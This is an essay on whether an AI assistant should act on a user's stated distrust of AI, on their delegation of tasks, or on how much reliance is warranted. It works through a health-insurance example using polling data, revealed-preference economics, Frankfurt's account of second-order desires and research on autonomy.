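# Whether an AI assistant should act on users' stated distrust or on their actual reliance

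## What people mean when they say they distrust AI and use it anyway

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Many people who use them say they do not trust them. Companies that build assistants must therefore decide whether an assistant should act on a user's stated distrust or on the reliance the same user shows by handing it something important. Psychologists know of similar mismatches in older settings, such as the privacy paradox, in which people say they value their privacy and then give up personal data for very little.

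A user might tell an assistant that they do not trust AI and, in the same message, ask it to pick their health insurance plan for next year and fill in the enrolment form. They attach the details of the plans on offer, a list of their medicines and the name of their doctor. The plan with the lowest monthly price may exclude the doctor, or leave the user paying thousands of dollars before the insurer pays anything, and they would probably have to keep that plan for a year.

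### Attitudes and behaviours

People use "trust" to describe both what a user thinks and what a user does, while psychologists mostly keep the word for the thinking. In one of the most cited definitions, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when its failure could harm them. Distrust is also an attitude. Someone who distrusts a system expects it, or the people behind it, to fail or mislead. This is more than a lack of trust, since a person who has never heard of chatbots neither trusts nor distrusts them.

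Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's opinion of the system. Delegation is reliance in which the system makes the choice or takes the action and the user does not decide case by case. The insurance user would have relied on the assistant if they had asked it to compare the plans and then enrolled in the one at the top. Handing over both the choice and the form is delegation. If they had read the comparison, rung a broker and chosen something else, they would have used the assistant without relying on it. This distinction matters below because most poll questions are about use.

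A user's reasons for relying on AI can change without changing their opinion of it. If enrolment closes tonight and the user cannot afford a broker, they have a much stronger reason to delegate, but they think no better of AI than before. In their review, Everett and colleagues describe the classic model, in which judging something trustworthy leads to trust and trust leads to trusting behaviour, and then list the ways it fails. Researchers have often found that people say they trust a system but don't use it. Fewer have studied the opposite pattern, but in one cross-cultural experiment that the review cites, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

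Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. To trust someone, they say, is to count on that person's good will or sense of obligation, and an AI system has neither. Even if they are right about machines, people may mean something else by the word. Participants in another study that Everett and colleagues cite found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". But if the philosophers are right that software has no motives, any suspicion the insurance user has about motives should be directed at the company that built it.

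### How large the gap is

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked how often they thought they could trust information that AI generates. Twenty-one percent answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". In the same survey, 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, 20% to get medical advice and 15% to get personal advice. A year earlier, the research figure was 37% and the trust figure 22% (Quinnipiac University, 2026), so research use rose by 14 points while trust barely changed.

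Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes and checks the parts that matter could reasonably answer "only some of the time", so those numbers don't show that people across the country are acting against their own opinions. There is also nothing inconsistent about the user who told the British consumer organisation Which? that they use AI tools daily, find them incredibly useful and still do not trust the output implicitly.

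Poll percentages also do not by themselves show that the same person both distrusts AI and relies on it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 27% trusted AI hardly ever and 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools; those could be the same people. Everyone who took medical advice from AI could belong to the 21% who mostly trust it. Only the research figure establishes an overlap, because 51% had used AI for research, more than the 21% who mostly trust it. Allowing for the 4% who gave no answer on trust, at least a quarter of adults must have researched something with AI while trusting it only some of the time or less.

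The same caution applies to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. In the survey, 71% said they trusted information about the government from AI chatbots only a little or not at all. Yet 11% got such information from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024, and another 11% did so at least once a week. These 22% could all be among the 29% who trusted chatbots at least a moderate amount. On a broader question, which AP-NORC (2026) reported in September, 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI chatbots and AI search results is factual and reliable.

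Polls that report both trust and use for the same people are better evidence, but their results conflict. In September 2025, Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reported that two in three Americans who use AI said they do not trust AI tools but use them anyway. A wave of this tracker, such as the one Ipsos (2025) ran on 9 and 10 September, covers roughly 1,080 adults, only some of whom use AI. The statement also combines distrust with continued use, so a person with mild reservations might well agree with it. In a separate Ipsos question, most people familiar with AI said they trust it to be accurate.

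NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a smaller gap. In November 2025 NORC asked 1,090 American adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" and split the answers by how often each person used AI in their personal life. Among daily users, 20% reported not much trust or none, compared with 80% of people who never used it. Weighting the answers by the size of each group implies that about a fifth of all adults use AI in their personal lives but have little or no trust in the information it provides. That is around a third of users, half the Ipsos figure. By the same calculation, about four in five adults who have no trust at all in AI's information never use it in their personal lives.

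Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* comes closer to measuring delegation. Researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. They used a nonprobability sample, so they relied on weighting to make it representative, whereas the Quinnipiac and NORC polls used random selection. They asked about use of major AI tools and about what role AI should have in particular decisions. While 72% had used at least one tool and 27% used AI every day, fewer than one in ten would let it decide without human supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. This figure shows use and worry in the same people, though worry is not quite distrust. The survey also covered decisions that institutions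 make about a person, and someone who would never let software decide their parole might happily let it choose their insurance.

Reliance is harder to find in the polls than use. Morning Consult questioned 1,501 adults in late May 2026 for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). More than a quarter had used AI for medical information in the past week, and as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it. Good Morning America reported in June that, according to the health research organisation KFF, 29% of Americans consult AI for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

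Many people use AI despite distrusting it, probably tens of millions in the United States if NORC's wording is the fairer one. Presumably fewer also let it make a whole decision for them, as the insurance user does.

### Four things a statement of distrust can be about

A Gallup scientist, Pablo Diego-Rosell, explained the limits of his own 37-country survey to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. The survey measures whether people trust AI to give accurate information. Trust in AI can also concern safety, fairness, privacy, or whether the system serves the user's interests. For the insurance user, it helps to sort the possibilities into four:

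- **Competence.** The assistant will misread a plan or get the sums wrong.
- **Honesty or hidden aims.** It will steer the user towards a plan that pays somebody else.
- **The company and its use of data.** Whoever runs it will keep the list of medicines, or sell it.
- **Effects on society.** AI will cost people their jobs or fill the internet with falsehoods, however well it handles this form.

People who use AI heavily have a better opinion of its overall effect than people who don't use it, but they are just as worried about their data. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 what impact AI would have over the next ten years. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. For personal privacy and data security, the figures were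 68% and 69%.

People can also distrust AI companies and still use AI heavily. According to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), 65% of people in battleground congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably in July 2026. Its national survey the previous December found that 77% used AI. The samples differ, so how many people do both is again a guess. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% said that the people and organisations leading AI development do not represent their interests, and 5% said they do.

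*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) examines which kinds of distrust people express without prompting. The group, at Drexel University, collected about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from 39 forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Five paid annotators read each of 2,690 posts and marked whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither, and on what grounds. The group then used language models to label the full collection, and found trust in 31% of posts and distrust in 26%. The table shows how often each ground appeared, as a share of all posts that expressed distrust. A post can have several grounds.

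| Ground for distrust | Posts | Share of distrustful posts | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 56,257 | 88% | Competence |
| Incompetence | 42,312 | 66% | Competence |
| Unfamiliarity | 24,469 | 38% | None |
| Opaqueness about data use | 24,407 | 38% | Company and data |
| Deception | 23,478 | 37% | Honesty, with some competence |
| Dishonesty | 17,631 | 28% | Honesty |
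| Malevolence | 10,303 | 16% | Hidden aims |

When people say they trust or distrust AI, they are talking about its competence far more often than anything else. According to Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, people ask whether the programs work more than whether the technology is good. Most posts, whether trusting or distrustful, drew on the writer's own experience with AI.

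The lower rows deserve less confidence than the top two. The models agreed closely with the annotators on unreliability and incompetence but much less on the moral categories. "Deception" covers hallucination, where a system states invented things as fact, so some of those posts are complaints about accuracy. Reddit's users are also younger and more technical than the public. The codebook had no category for effects on society, so the table can't show how much people care about them. AP-NORC's respondents cared a good deal, with 52% expecting AI to do more harm than good for society over the next decade and 14% expecting the reverse.

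The model that labelled the posts classed only 1% as expressing both trust and distrust, but it caught just 15% of the mixed posts that annotators had identified. People with mixed views, like the insurance user, are surely more common than its labels indicate.

So if an assistant knew nothing else about the insurance user, its best guess would be that the user distrusts its competence. That guess would often be incomplete, and the four kinds of distrust call for quite different replies.

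A user who doubts the assistant's competence needs information they can check. The assistant can show the yearly cost of each plan for this user's medicines, cite the line in the plan document that each figure comes from, and say that it has not confirmed whether the doctor is in the network.

None of that helps much if the user worries that the assistant has hidden aims, because correct sums can still support a biased recommendation. It is more useful to know whether the assistant's owner earns a commission from any insurer or sells advertising, and why the assistant rejected each of the other plans. The name of an independent adviser also helps more than the assistant's assurance that it is honest, which means little because a dishonest system would say the same.

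A user worried about data may welcome the recommendation but object to the form. The assistant can compare plans using a list of medicines without the user's name, explain what the company stores, and leave the identity fields blank for the user to complete.

Some users think AI is bad for society, perhaps because of its effect on jobs, but still use it because they need a decent insurance plan by Friday. Warnings about calculation errors don't address their objection, and no answer about deductibles will change it. They may simply want the assistant to do the job well, or they may prefer on principle to deal with a person, in which case the assistant should give them a phone number.

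The assistant's designer can take one of three positions on this user. The assistant can act on what the user does, treating the request as the best evidence of what the user wants, and so pick the plan and fill in the form. It can act on what the user says, letting the stated distrust limit what it does with the request, and so leave the decision to the user. Or it can act on how much reliance is warranted, encouraging the user to depend on it only as far as it is likely to be right about insurance plans, or better than the user's alternative.

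## The case for acting on what users do

An assistant that acts on what users do treats the insurance user's request like anyone else's and doesn't mention the user's remark about distrusting AI. The case for this draws on an idea economists have used since the 1930s, that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their answers to questions.

### Revealed preference

Economists once explained choices by utility, roughly the pleasure or satisfaction a person gets from something, but they had no accurate way to measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting from choices, which anyone can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he wanted to define preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states.

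This only works if choices follow a pattern, so Samuelson set a condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person takes plan A when plan B is also available, they must never take B when A is available, whatever else is on offer. Someone who takes A from a menu of A and B, and then takes B from a menu of A, B and C, breaks the condition.

The condition applies only to people's choices, not to what they say. A person could choose plan A every year while calling its insurer dishonest and still be consistent. By this test, the insurance user who criticises AI and then delegates to it is also consistent. They would be inconsistent only if they delegated the choice once and later, with the same options available, insisted on making it themselves.

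Later economists turned the idea into a working method. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stricter version of the condition has the same consequences for consumer demand as the theory Samuelson wanted to replace, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use these results to predict what people will choose in situations that nobody has observed, as Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Beck rejects the stronger claim, accepted by many economists, that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. The designer of an assistant can also reject that claim and still think that what people choose is better evidence than what they say.

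The usual reason for trusting what people do over what they say is that their choices have consequences for them. A bad plan could cost the insurance user thousands of dollars, while telling a chatbot that they distrust AI has no consequences for them, even if they mean it. According to *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), economists have historically dismissed people's accounts of their own preferences as "cheap talk" for this reason. Beshears and colleagues think the dismissal goes too far.

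### Arguments for doing the task without comment

The request is also something the user said. It is about this form and these plans, whereas the remark was about AI in general, and people usually follow the more specific of two statements. For example, a passenger who tells a taxi driver that they hate cars still wants to be driven to the station.

The request may also already reflect the user's distrust. Philosophers distinguish a partial preference, which concerns one aspect of a choice, from a total preference, which takes everything into account. The user presumably weighed their distrust along with the deadline, the price of advice and their dislike of paperwork before making the request. If the assistant then does less because of the distrust, it counts the distrust twice. I think this is a good argument as long as the user did some weighing.

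The distrust may also be unrelated to the task. Many people dislike AI companies and still use their products. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, lists distrust of institutions among the reasons people underuse AI that would benefit them. If an assistant did less for users who dislike its maker, they would get worse insurance and the company wouldn't change. But a designer can't assume that a user's distrust is of this kind. In the Reddit posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected, most distrustful writers complained that AI was unreliable, which is related to the task.

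A user who doubts the assistant's competence can still have good reason to delegate to it if the alternatives are worse. Suppose the assistant finds the right plan 85% of the time, the user working alone finds it 70% of the time, and a broker who charges $250 finds it 95% of the time. If a wrong plan costs an extra $2,000 over the year, the expected cost of a mistake is $2,000 multiplied by the chance of choosing a wrong plan.

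| Who chooses | Chance of a wrong plan | Expected cost of a mistake | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user alone | 30% | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| The assistant | 15% | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| The broker | 5% | $100 | $250 | $350 |

The user can reasonably use the assistant while believing, correctly, that it makes mistakes. Even if they believed it was right only 75% of the time, they would expect to lose $500 by delegating, which is worse than paying the broker but better than choosing alone. The same calculation can include privacy concerns. On the figures in the table, a user with no broker should do the work themselves only if keeping their list of medicines private is worth more than $300 to them.

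The answer depends on the stakes, because the broker's extra accuracy is worth the fee once a wrong plan costs more than $2,500. It also depends on the 85% figure being correct, and the user's decision to delegate is not evidence that it is. Irlenbusch makes the general point that nobody can tell from delegation alone whether reliance on a system is warranted.

The remaining argument is that second-guessing an adult's choice is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with that choice for the person's own good. The insurance user stated their opinion of AI before asking for help, so an assistant that hands the decision back assumes they overlooked their own opinion. It also gives them worse service than it gives a user who never mentioned distrust, so people would soon learn not to mention it. The charge of paternalism is much weaker against an assistant that only tells the user something they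 don't know, since the user can still go ahead.

### When choices mislead

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, disputed the assumption that people's choices always express their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who, out of politeness, takes nothing when the only fruit left in the bowl is an apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices violate Samuelson's condition, though there is nothing odd about them, and an observer who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that she doesn't want apples.

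In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor who would stay for tea goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what the visitor thinks of the host. A user might likewise let an assistant choose their health plan until it also offers to sell them life insurance. Their earlier willingness to delegate depended on believing that the assistant was acting in their interest.

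Sen also argued that people with few options may lower their expectations and accept what they have, so that their choices are a poor guide to their interests. Someone who has never been able to afford professional advice might settle for a chatbot. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, contrasts this view with the liberal tradition of accepting people's choices as a reasonable guide to what they value. Whichever view is right, an assistant that refused to help would leave such a user with even fewer options.

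Beshears and colleagues offer a more practical guide to when choices mislead. They separate revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and name five circumstances in which the two tend to differ.

One is passive choice. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months if they had to sign up for it. Where the company enrolled them unless they objected, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Those figures can't both show what employees wanted. The insurance user's behaviour is better evidence of what they want, because they typed the request themselves. If an enrolment website had a box marked "let AI choose" that was already ticked, leaving it ticked would be very weak evidence that the user wanted AI to choose.

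Complexity and inexperience are harder to dismiss. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and Beshears and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes that people learn to avoid. Cardholders can learn quickly from a late fee, but people who buy insurance once a year learn slowly and rarely find out how the plans they rejected would have turned out. They may be no better at judging who should choose a plan for them than at choosing one themselves.

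Marketing also affects what people choose. Index funds that track the same 500 American companies charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and investors pay the higher fees partly because of branding. AI companies advertise too, so a user's willingness to delegate may come partly from advertising.

The last circumstance is a choice with drawbacks now and benefits later, which Beshears and colleagues work through with numbers. Suppose that reading the plan documents takes effort worth 4 units and brings a benefit worth 6 in the following period, and that the user counts anything not immediate at half its value. A week ahead, the reading looks worthwhile, because half of 6 minus half of 4 is 1. On the night, the effort counts in full, and 3 minus 4 is −1, so the user puts it off. The user has made two conflicting choices, and behaviour alone can't settle which one to respect. A request to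 delegate might come from that impatience, or it might be a sensible remedy for it, since the assistant takes over most of the reading.

Beshears and colleagues also suggest giving choices more weight when people say they are confident in them. This weakens the case for ignoring the insurance user's remark, because someone who says they distrust AI may not be confident in their choice to use it. But a person can distrust AI and still be sure they should use it, just as they can have a low opinion of the only bus into town and take it without hesitation. One general remark isn't enough to tell whether the user doubts only the AI or also their decision to use it.

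A defender of acting on the request can accept all of this and still argue that the assistant has no better guide to the user's real aims. In theory it could act on the user's reflective preference, which is what they would want after informed and unhurried thought. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work out what that would be, and the assistant has only a short message and some attachments to go on. Beshears and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about governments. They think governments should offer advice when the different measures of people's interests agree and withdraw when the measures conflict. They compare this role to that of a doctor, whose authority the patient has delegated and can take back.

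This reply works for the user's aims but not for their beliefs. Beck retells an example in which Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado and eats a spoonful. We shouldn't infer from this that Sam likes wasabi. An insurance user who delegates because they wrongly think the assistant has checked the insurer's list of doctors is making the same sort of mistake. The assistant can correct that mistake without having to work out what the user really wants.

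### What the assistant does with the insurance request

A user who delegates the choice shows that they want the assistant to make it, but the assistant still has to work out what they want from a plan. The attachments help, since a person who supplies their doctor's name probably wants to keep that doctor. The assistant calculates what each plan would cost over a year with the user's medicines and checks whether the doctor is in the network. It might ask whether the user expects an operation next year, if the answer would change the result. Then it picks a plan, fills in the form and briefly explains the choice, including anything it could not confirm.

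The assistant would do the same for a user who had praised AI. It doesn't promise that it is trustworthy, add extra warnings or ask whether the user is sure about delegating. If the doctor's status is uncertain, it tells the user, whatever their opinion of AI, because the uncertainty is relevant to the choice.

The case for proceeding like this would fail if some facts were different. If the user had written "I don't trust you to get my medicines right", the assistant could no longer treat the distrust as a general opinion, because it would be about the task itself. If the assistant found the right plan only 60% of the time, the user would do better alone, even if they had delegated willingly. The comparison would also change if there were a free, more accurate adviser the user had never heard of. And if the assistant's owner earned a commission from one of the insurers, the user would have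 delegated without knowing whom the assistant was working for.

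## The case for acting on what users say

An assistant that acts on what users say treats the insurance user's remark as an instruction to follow until the user tells it to stop. With each recommendation, it shows its reasons, points out what the user should check and leaves the final choice to the user.

On this view, the assistant should do what the user requests and use their remark about distrust to decide how to do it. For example, a taxi passenger who doesn't trust the driver would probably like to see the route on a map. This distinction also addresses the complaint that the assistant counts the distrust twice. The user may have weighed their distrust when deciding whether to use AI, but that decision doesn't determine how they want the AI to work. If their distrust didn't affect that either, they had little reason to mention it.

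The distrust may also be useful to the user. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) use "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful stance towards some uses of AI. In their example, a health insurer uses software to predict its customers' illnesses and raises premiums based on the predictions. Even if independent agencies had certified the software, customers could reasonably distrust it, because the insurer makes money by overestimating their risk. The same person can trust a system with one task and distrust it with another. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, propose that some distrust alongside trust helps people avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance. An assistant that ignores a user's stated distrust gives up that help.

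### Wanting to delegate and wishing not to

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. According to Pomona College's course notes on his essay, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because the person also wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor has the second-order desire without the volition because he wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt (2005) later described the underlying ability as standing back from one's own feelings and approving or disapproving of them.

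Frankfurt compares three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wishes the craving did not move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he should act on. Nobody could tell them apart by watching what they do.

Three insurance users could likewise send identical requests. One dislikes how readily they hand tasks over and wishes they had the patience to compare the plans themselves. Another is glad to be rid of the job, and a third has never thought about it. An assistant that looks only at the request must treat them alike, and what they say may be the only evidence that they differ. This matters because, on Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict does not act of his own free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), several theories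 of self-government share the intuition that an action isn't fully a person's own if they reject it even while doing it.

Frankfurt's argument applies to someone who says "I hate that I ask this thing about everything", which expresses a second-order desire. But "I don't trust AI" does not express one, since a user can expect mistakes and still be happy to delegate.

Some people regret letting an assistant act for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Claude's maker, Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way. That is probably an undercount, since people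 who regret taking advice often don't go back to tell the adviser. The risk was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships, and an insurance form is less personal.

Second-order desires can be mistaken too. Someone brought up to think that asking for help is weak might wish they never delegated, and might be freer if they ignored the wish. Pomona College's notes raise this kind of doubt, and also the objection that stopping at the second order seems arbitrary when people could have third- and fourth-order desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt eventually answered that a person need only be satisfied with a motive, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance towards it. A single message is weak evidence of resistance, but weekly complaints about the same habit are much better evidence.

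### How heavier use can leave a person worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how people can use something more and benefit less. Their model describes a person looking through posts or videos on an online platform. They assume that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so greed can't explain the result. The other assumptions are these:

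1. The user has a deliberate self and an impulsive self, and only the deliberate self's preferences count as what the user really wants.
2. Each item is worth *v* on average to the deliberate self and takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere.
3. After each item, the deliberate self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
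5. The deliberate self foresees all this and opens the platform only if it expects to gain overall.
6. The platform can measure how long people stay but not how much they gain.

A visit therefore has two phases. The deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v*−*W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1−*p*) items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

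Expected number of items = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

Expected gain = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.9, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Visits are longest when *p* is 10/11. The user then views 20 items and gains nothing, and if *p* rises any further they quit. If the platform instead leaves *p* at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, so that *q* is 0.95, the user also views 20 items but gains 20. The platform can't use visit length to tell these two cases apart.

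It could ask users, though. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying them about how much time they want to spend and comparing the answers with how much they do spend. In the third row of the table, the user wants 10 items and views 19. Similarly, a user might want to hand an assistant 10 decisions a month and end up handing over 19, because every answer ends with an offer to take care of something else. If that user says they rely on AI too much, the remark is evidence that they didn't want to hand over the extra nine, which their behaviour alone doesn't show.

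The model shows that this can happen but gives no evidence that it does with AI assistants. It also fits the insurance request badly, since nobody enrols in one health plan after another on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against assuming that whatever tempts people is bad for them. If value rises with moreishness, so that *v* is 2 + *p*, the user in the example does best when *p* is about 0.68, with a gain of 14.7 from about 12 items. Similarly, an assistant that is pleasant to use may be both more tempting and more helpful.

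### Skills, values and the habit of delegating

Even people who are content to delegate may lose some autonomy by doing so. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people are autonomous in a field only if they can judge well in it and hold values that are their own. They think AI advice can weaken both.

Competence suffers partly because AI systems give few signs of failure. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during a scan knows the image will be unreliable, but a wrong deductible in a chatbot's answer looks just like a right one. Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to work unaided, as they relied more on AI. In another study, auditors who had mostly worked with support systems did worse at audit tasks than other auditors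 with similar experience. Students who had used AI prompts to write feedback on each other's work wrote shorter, more generic comments once researchers removed the prompts. That experiment didn't follow them for long, so it is better evidence of dependence than of lost skill. People may also lose confidence in their own judgement, which makes them less likely to overrule the system when it is wrong.

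Users' values are harder to observe. If an assistant ranks health insurance plans by yearly cost every autumn, a user might gradually come to care more about cost than about keeping their doctor, without deciding to.

For a single user, the main danger may be a growing tendency to delegate, more than any one piece of bad advice. When an assistant gives good advice, the user learns that it is reliable and that their own effort added little. So they delegate more, get less practice and have even more reason to delegate next time. A bad assistant would frustrate users enough that they went back to thinking for themselves. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, so the user may never notice that they are giving anything up.

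People have always handed work to tools and experts, and few miss skills such as reading paper maps. For most skills, this is a good reply to worries about losing them. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may lose nothing important if they produce better code with AI. Sharma and colleagues say the same of sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS. In their view, losing a skill is harmful when people need it to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. A map takes over only navigation, but people can ask a general assistant what they should do about almost anything. Successful delegation probably encourages more of it, though it is much less certain that this leaves most people worse off.

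The insurance user reads plan documents only once a year, so they have little skill at it to lose. But deciding whether their doctor is worth an extra $400 draws on judgement they need in many other decisions. This argument therefore supports letting the assistant do the arithmetic while the user makes the trade-off.

### Whether the remark deserves this much weight

One objection is that the user may have been in a bad mood, or may have repeated what their friends say about AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey, gives this objection some support. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to take over more of a task, but their general attitude to AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors. If the insurance user only meant that they dislike AI, the assistant can infer little from the remark about how they want the form done.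 One reply is that the user did say "trust", and that a user in a bad mood can cancel the instruction by typing "just pick one".

People also say cautious things because they want to look prudent. This is a bigger problem in a telephone poll than in a private conversation with software, where users have little reason to try to impress anyone. Someone who wants to look careful often also wants to be careful, and on this view the assistant should respect that kind of second-order desire. Still, if the user skips every explanation, the assistant should make the explanations shorter.

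The objection that checking takes time and effort is more serious, because the user never asked to do it. In the earlier example, the assistant chose a wrong plan 15% of the time and each mistake cost $2,000. If the user corrected a third of those mistakes, twenty minutes of checking would save them $100 on average. But if they also replaced one in seventeen of the assistant's correct choices with a wrong plan, the saving would disappear. This could easily happen. According to Paaßen and colleagues, psychologists have found that a distrustful frame of mind makes people better at resisting false information but also more likely to reject true information. Stopping to evaluate a claim helps mainly those who already know something about the subject.

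The best reply is that the assistant should choose what the user checks. Someone who knows nothing about insurance can phone the doctor's office to ask whether it accepts a plan, but would struggle to recalculate the yearly costs. Experiments are needed to find out whether prompts to check improve people's decisions.

A user who says they don't trust AI but asks an assistant to choose their insurance probably doesn't want it to refuse. Someone might object that taking the remark literally requires refusal, but that interpretation would make the request pointless, and there are at least three others to consider.

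### Veto, verification or experience

A user can mean the remark as a **veto**, which lets the AI help but not decide. For example, "I don't want a machine choosing my insurance" is a veto, so the assistant should compare the plans without picking one. The insurance user's message, however, is hard to read as a veto because it asks the assistant to pick.

Users who say they distrust an AI assistant but still ask it for a recommendation may want one they can check. This interpretation fits both the remark and the request.

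Users who say they distrust the assistant may also be describing a past experience. Perhaps a chatbot once told them that a plan covered their medicine, and the pharmacy then charged them $300. A general explanation of the assistant's recommendation would do little for these users. They need the assistant to show them the medicine in the plan's list of covered drugs, or admit that it can't. The assistant can find out by asking whether something went wrong before.

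If the user doesn't explain, the safest guess is that they want to verify the assistant's work. A user who meant the remark as a veto still makes the final choice, and a user who had a bad experience can at least see where the figures come from. The guess works worst when the user meant nothing by the remark, because they have to read an explanation and make a choice they had hoped to avoid.

### Handing the insurance choice back

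On this view, the assistant does the same calculations for the user as for anyone else, but it doesn't enrol them. It might report that one plan would cost $400 less over the year and that a second plan lists the user's doctor. It says which plan it would choose and why, with a source for each figure. It suggests confirming before signing that the doctor's office accepts the plan and that the plan will still cover the user's most expensive medicine next year. It fills in the form except for the choice of plan and the signature.

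If the user replies "just pick one", the assistant picks one and completes the form, because an instruction about this decision overrides the general remark. The assistant shows its reasons again the next time the user asks for something important, unless they have asked for the same treatment in future.

The assistant also has to say at the top of its answer that the user is not yet enrolled. Someone who asked for a completed form may close the window thinking they have one, and if enrolment ends that night, they could start the year without insurance.

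## The case for acting on how much reliance is warranted

The third position treats the insurance user's remark and request as evidence about how much reliance on the assistant would serve them, but neither is enough to decide the question. The request suggests that the user is short of time or thinks the alternatives are worse. The remark suggests that they expect mistakes or dislike something about AI. The assistant also needs to know how often it is wrong about insurance plans, which doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Similarly, a doctor whose patient distrusts pills but takes them anyway would want to know both facts, but would still set the dose mainly by the illness.

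### Two standards for warranted reliance

Warranted reliance can be defined by accuracy or by endorsement. Reliance on an assistant meets the accuracy standard when the assistant is likely to do better than the person's alternative, allowing for the harm a mistake would do. Under the endorsement standard, the right amount of reliance is whatever the person would endorse after informed reflection. The two standards usually lead to the same answer, because most people who thought about it would want the better adviser.

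The accuracy and endorsement standards can conflict, though. In the earlier example, users who chose a plan alone lost an average of $600 a year through mistakes, while those who delegated lost $300. Suppose a widow knows these figures and still wants to choose her own plan, because her husband always handled the money and she wants to run her own affairs. She should delegate by the accuracy standard, but by the endorsement standard she should choose for herself and accept losing the extra $300 a year, and it would be strange to call that choice a mistake.

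The opposite conflict is also possible. If a wrong plan cost $5,000, the broker would be the better choice, costing an average of $500 a year including the fee, compared with $750 for the assistant. A user who finds it exhausting to phone strangers might know this and still prefer the assistant.

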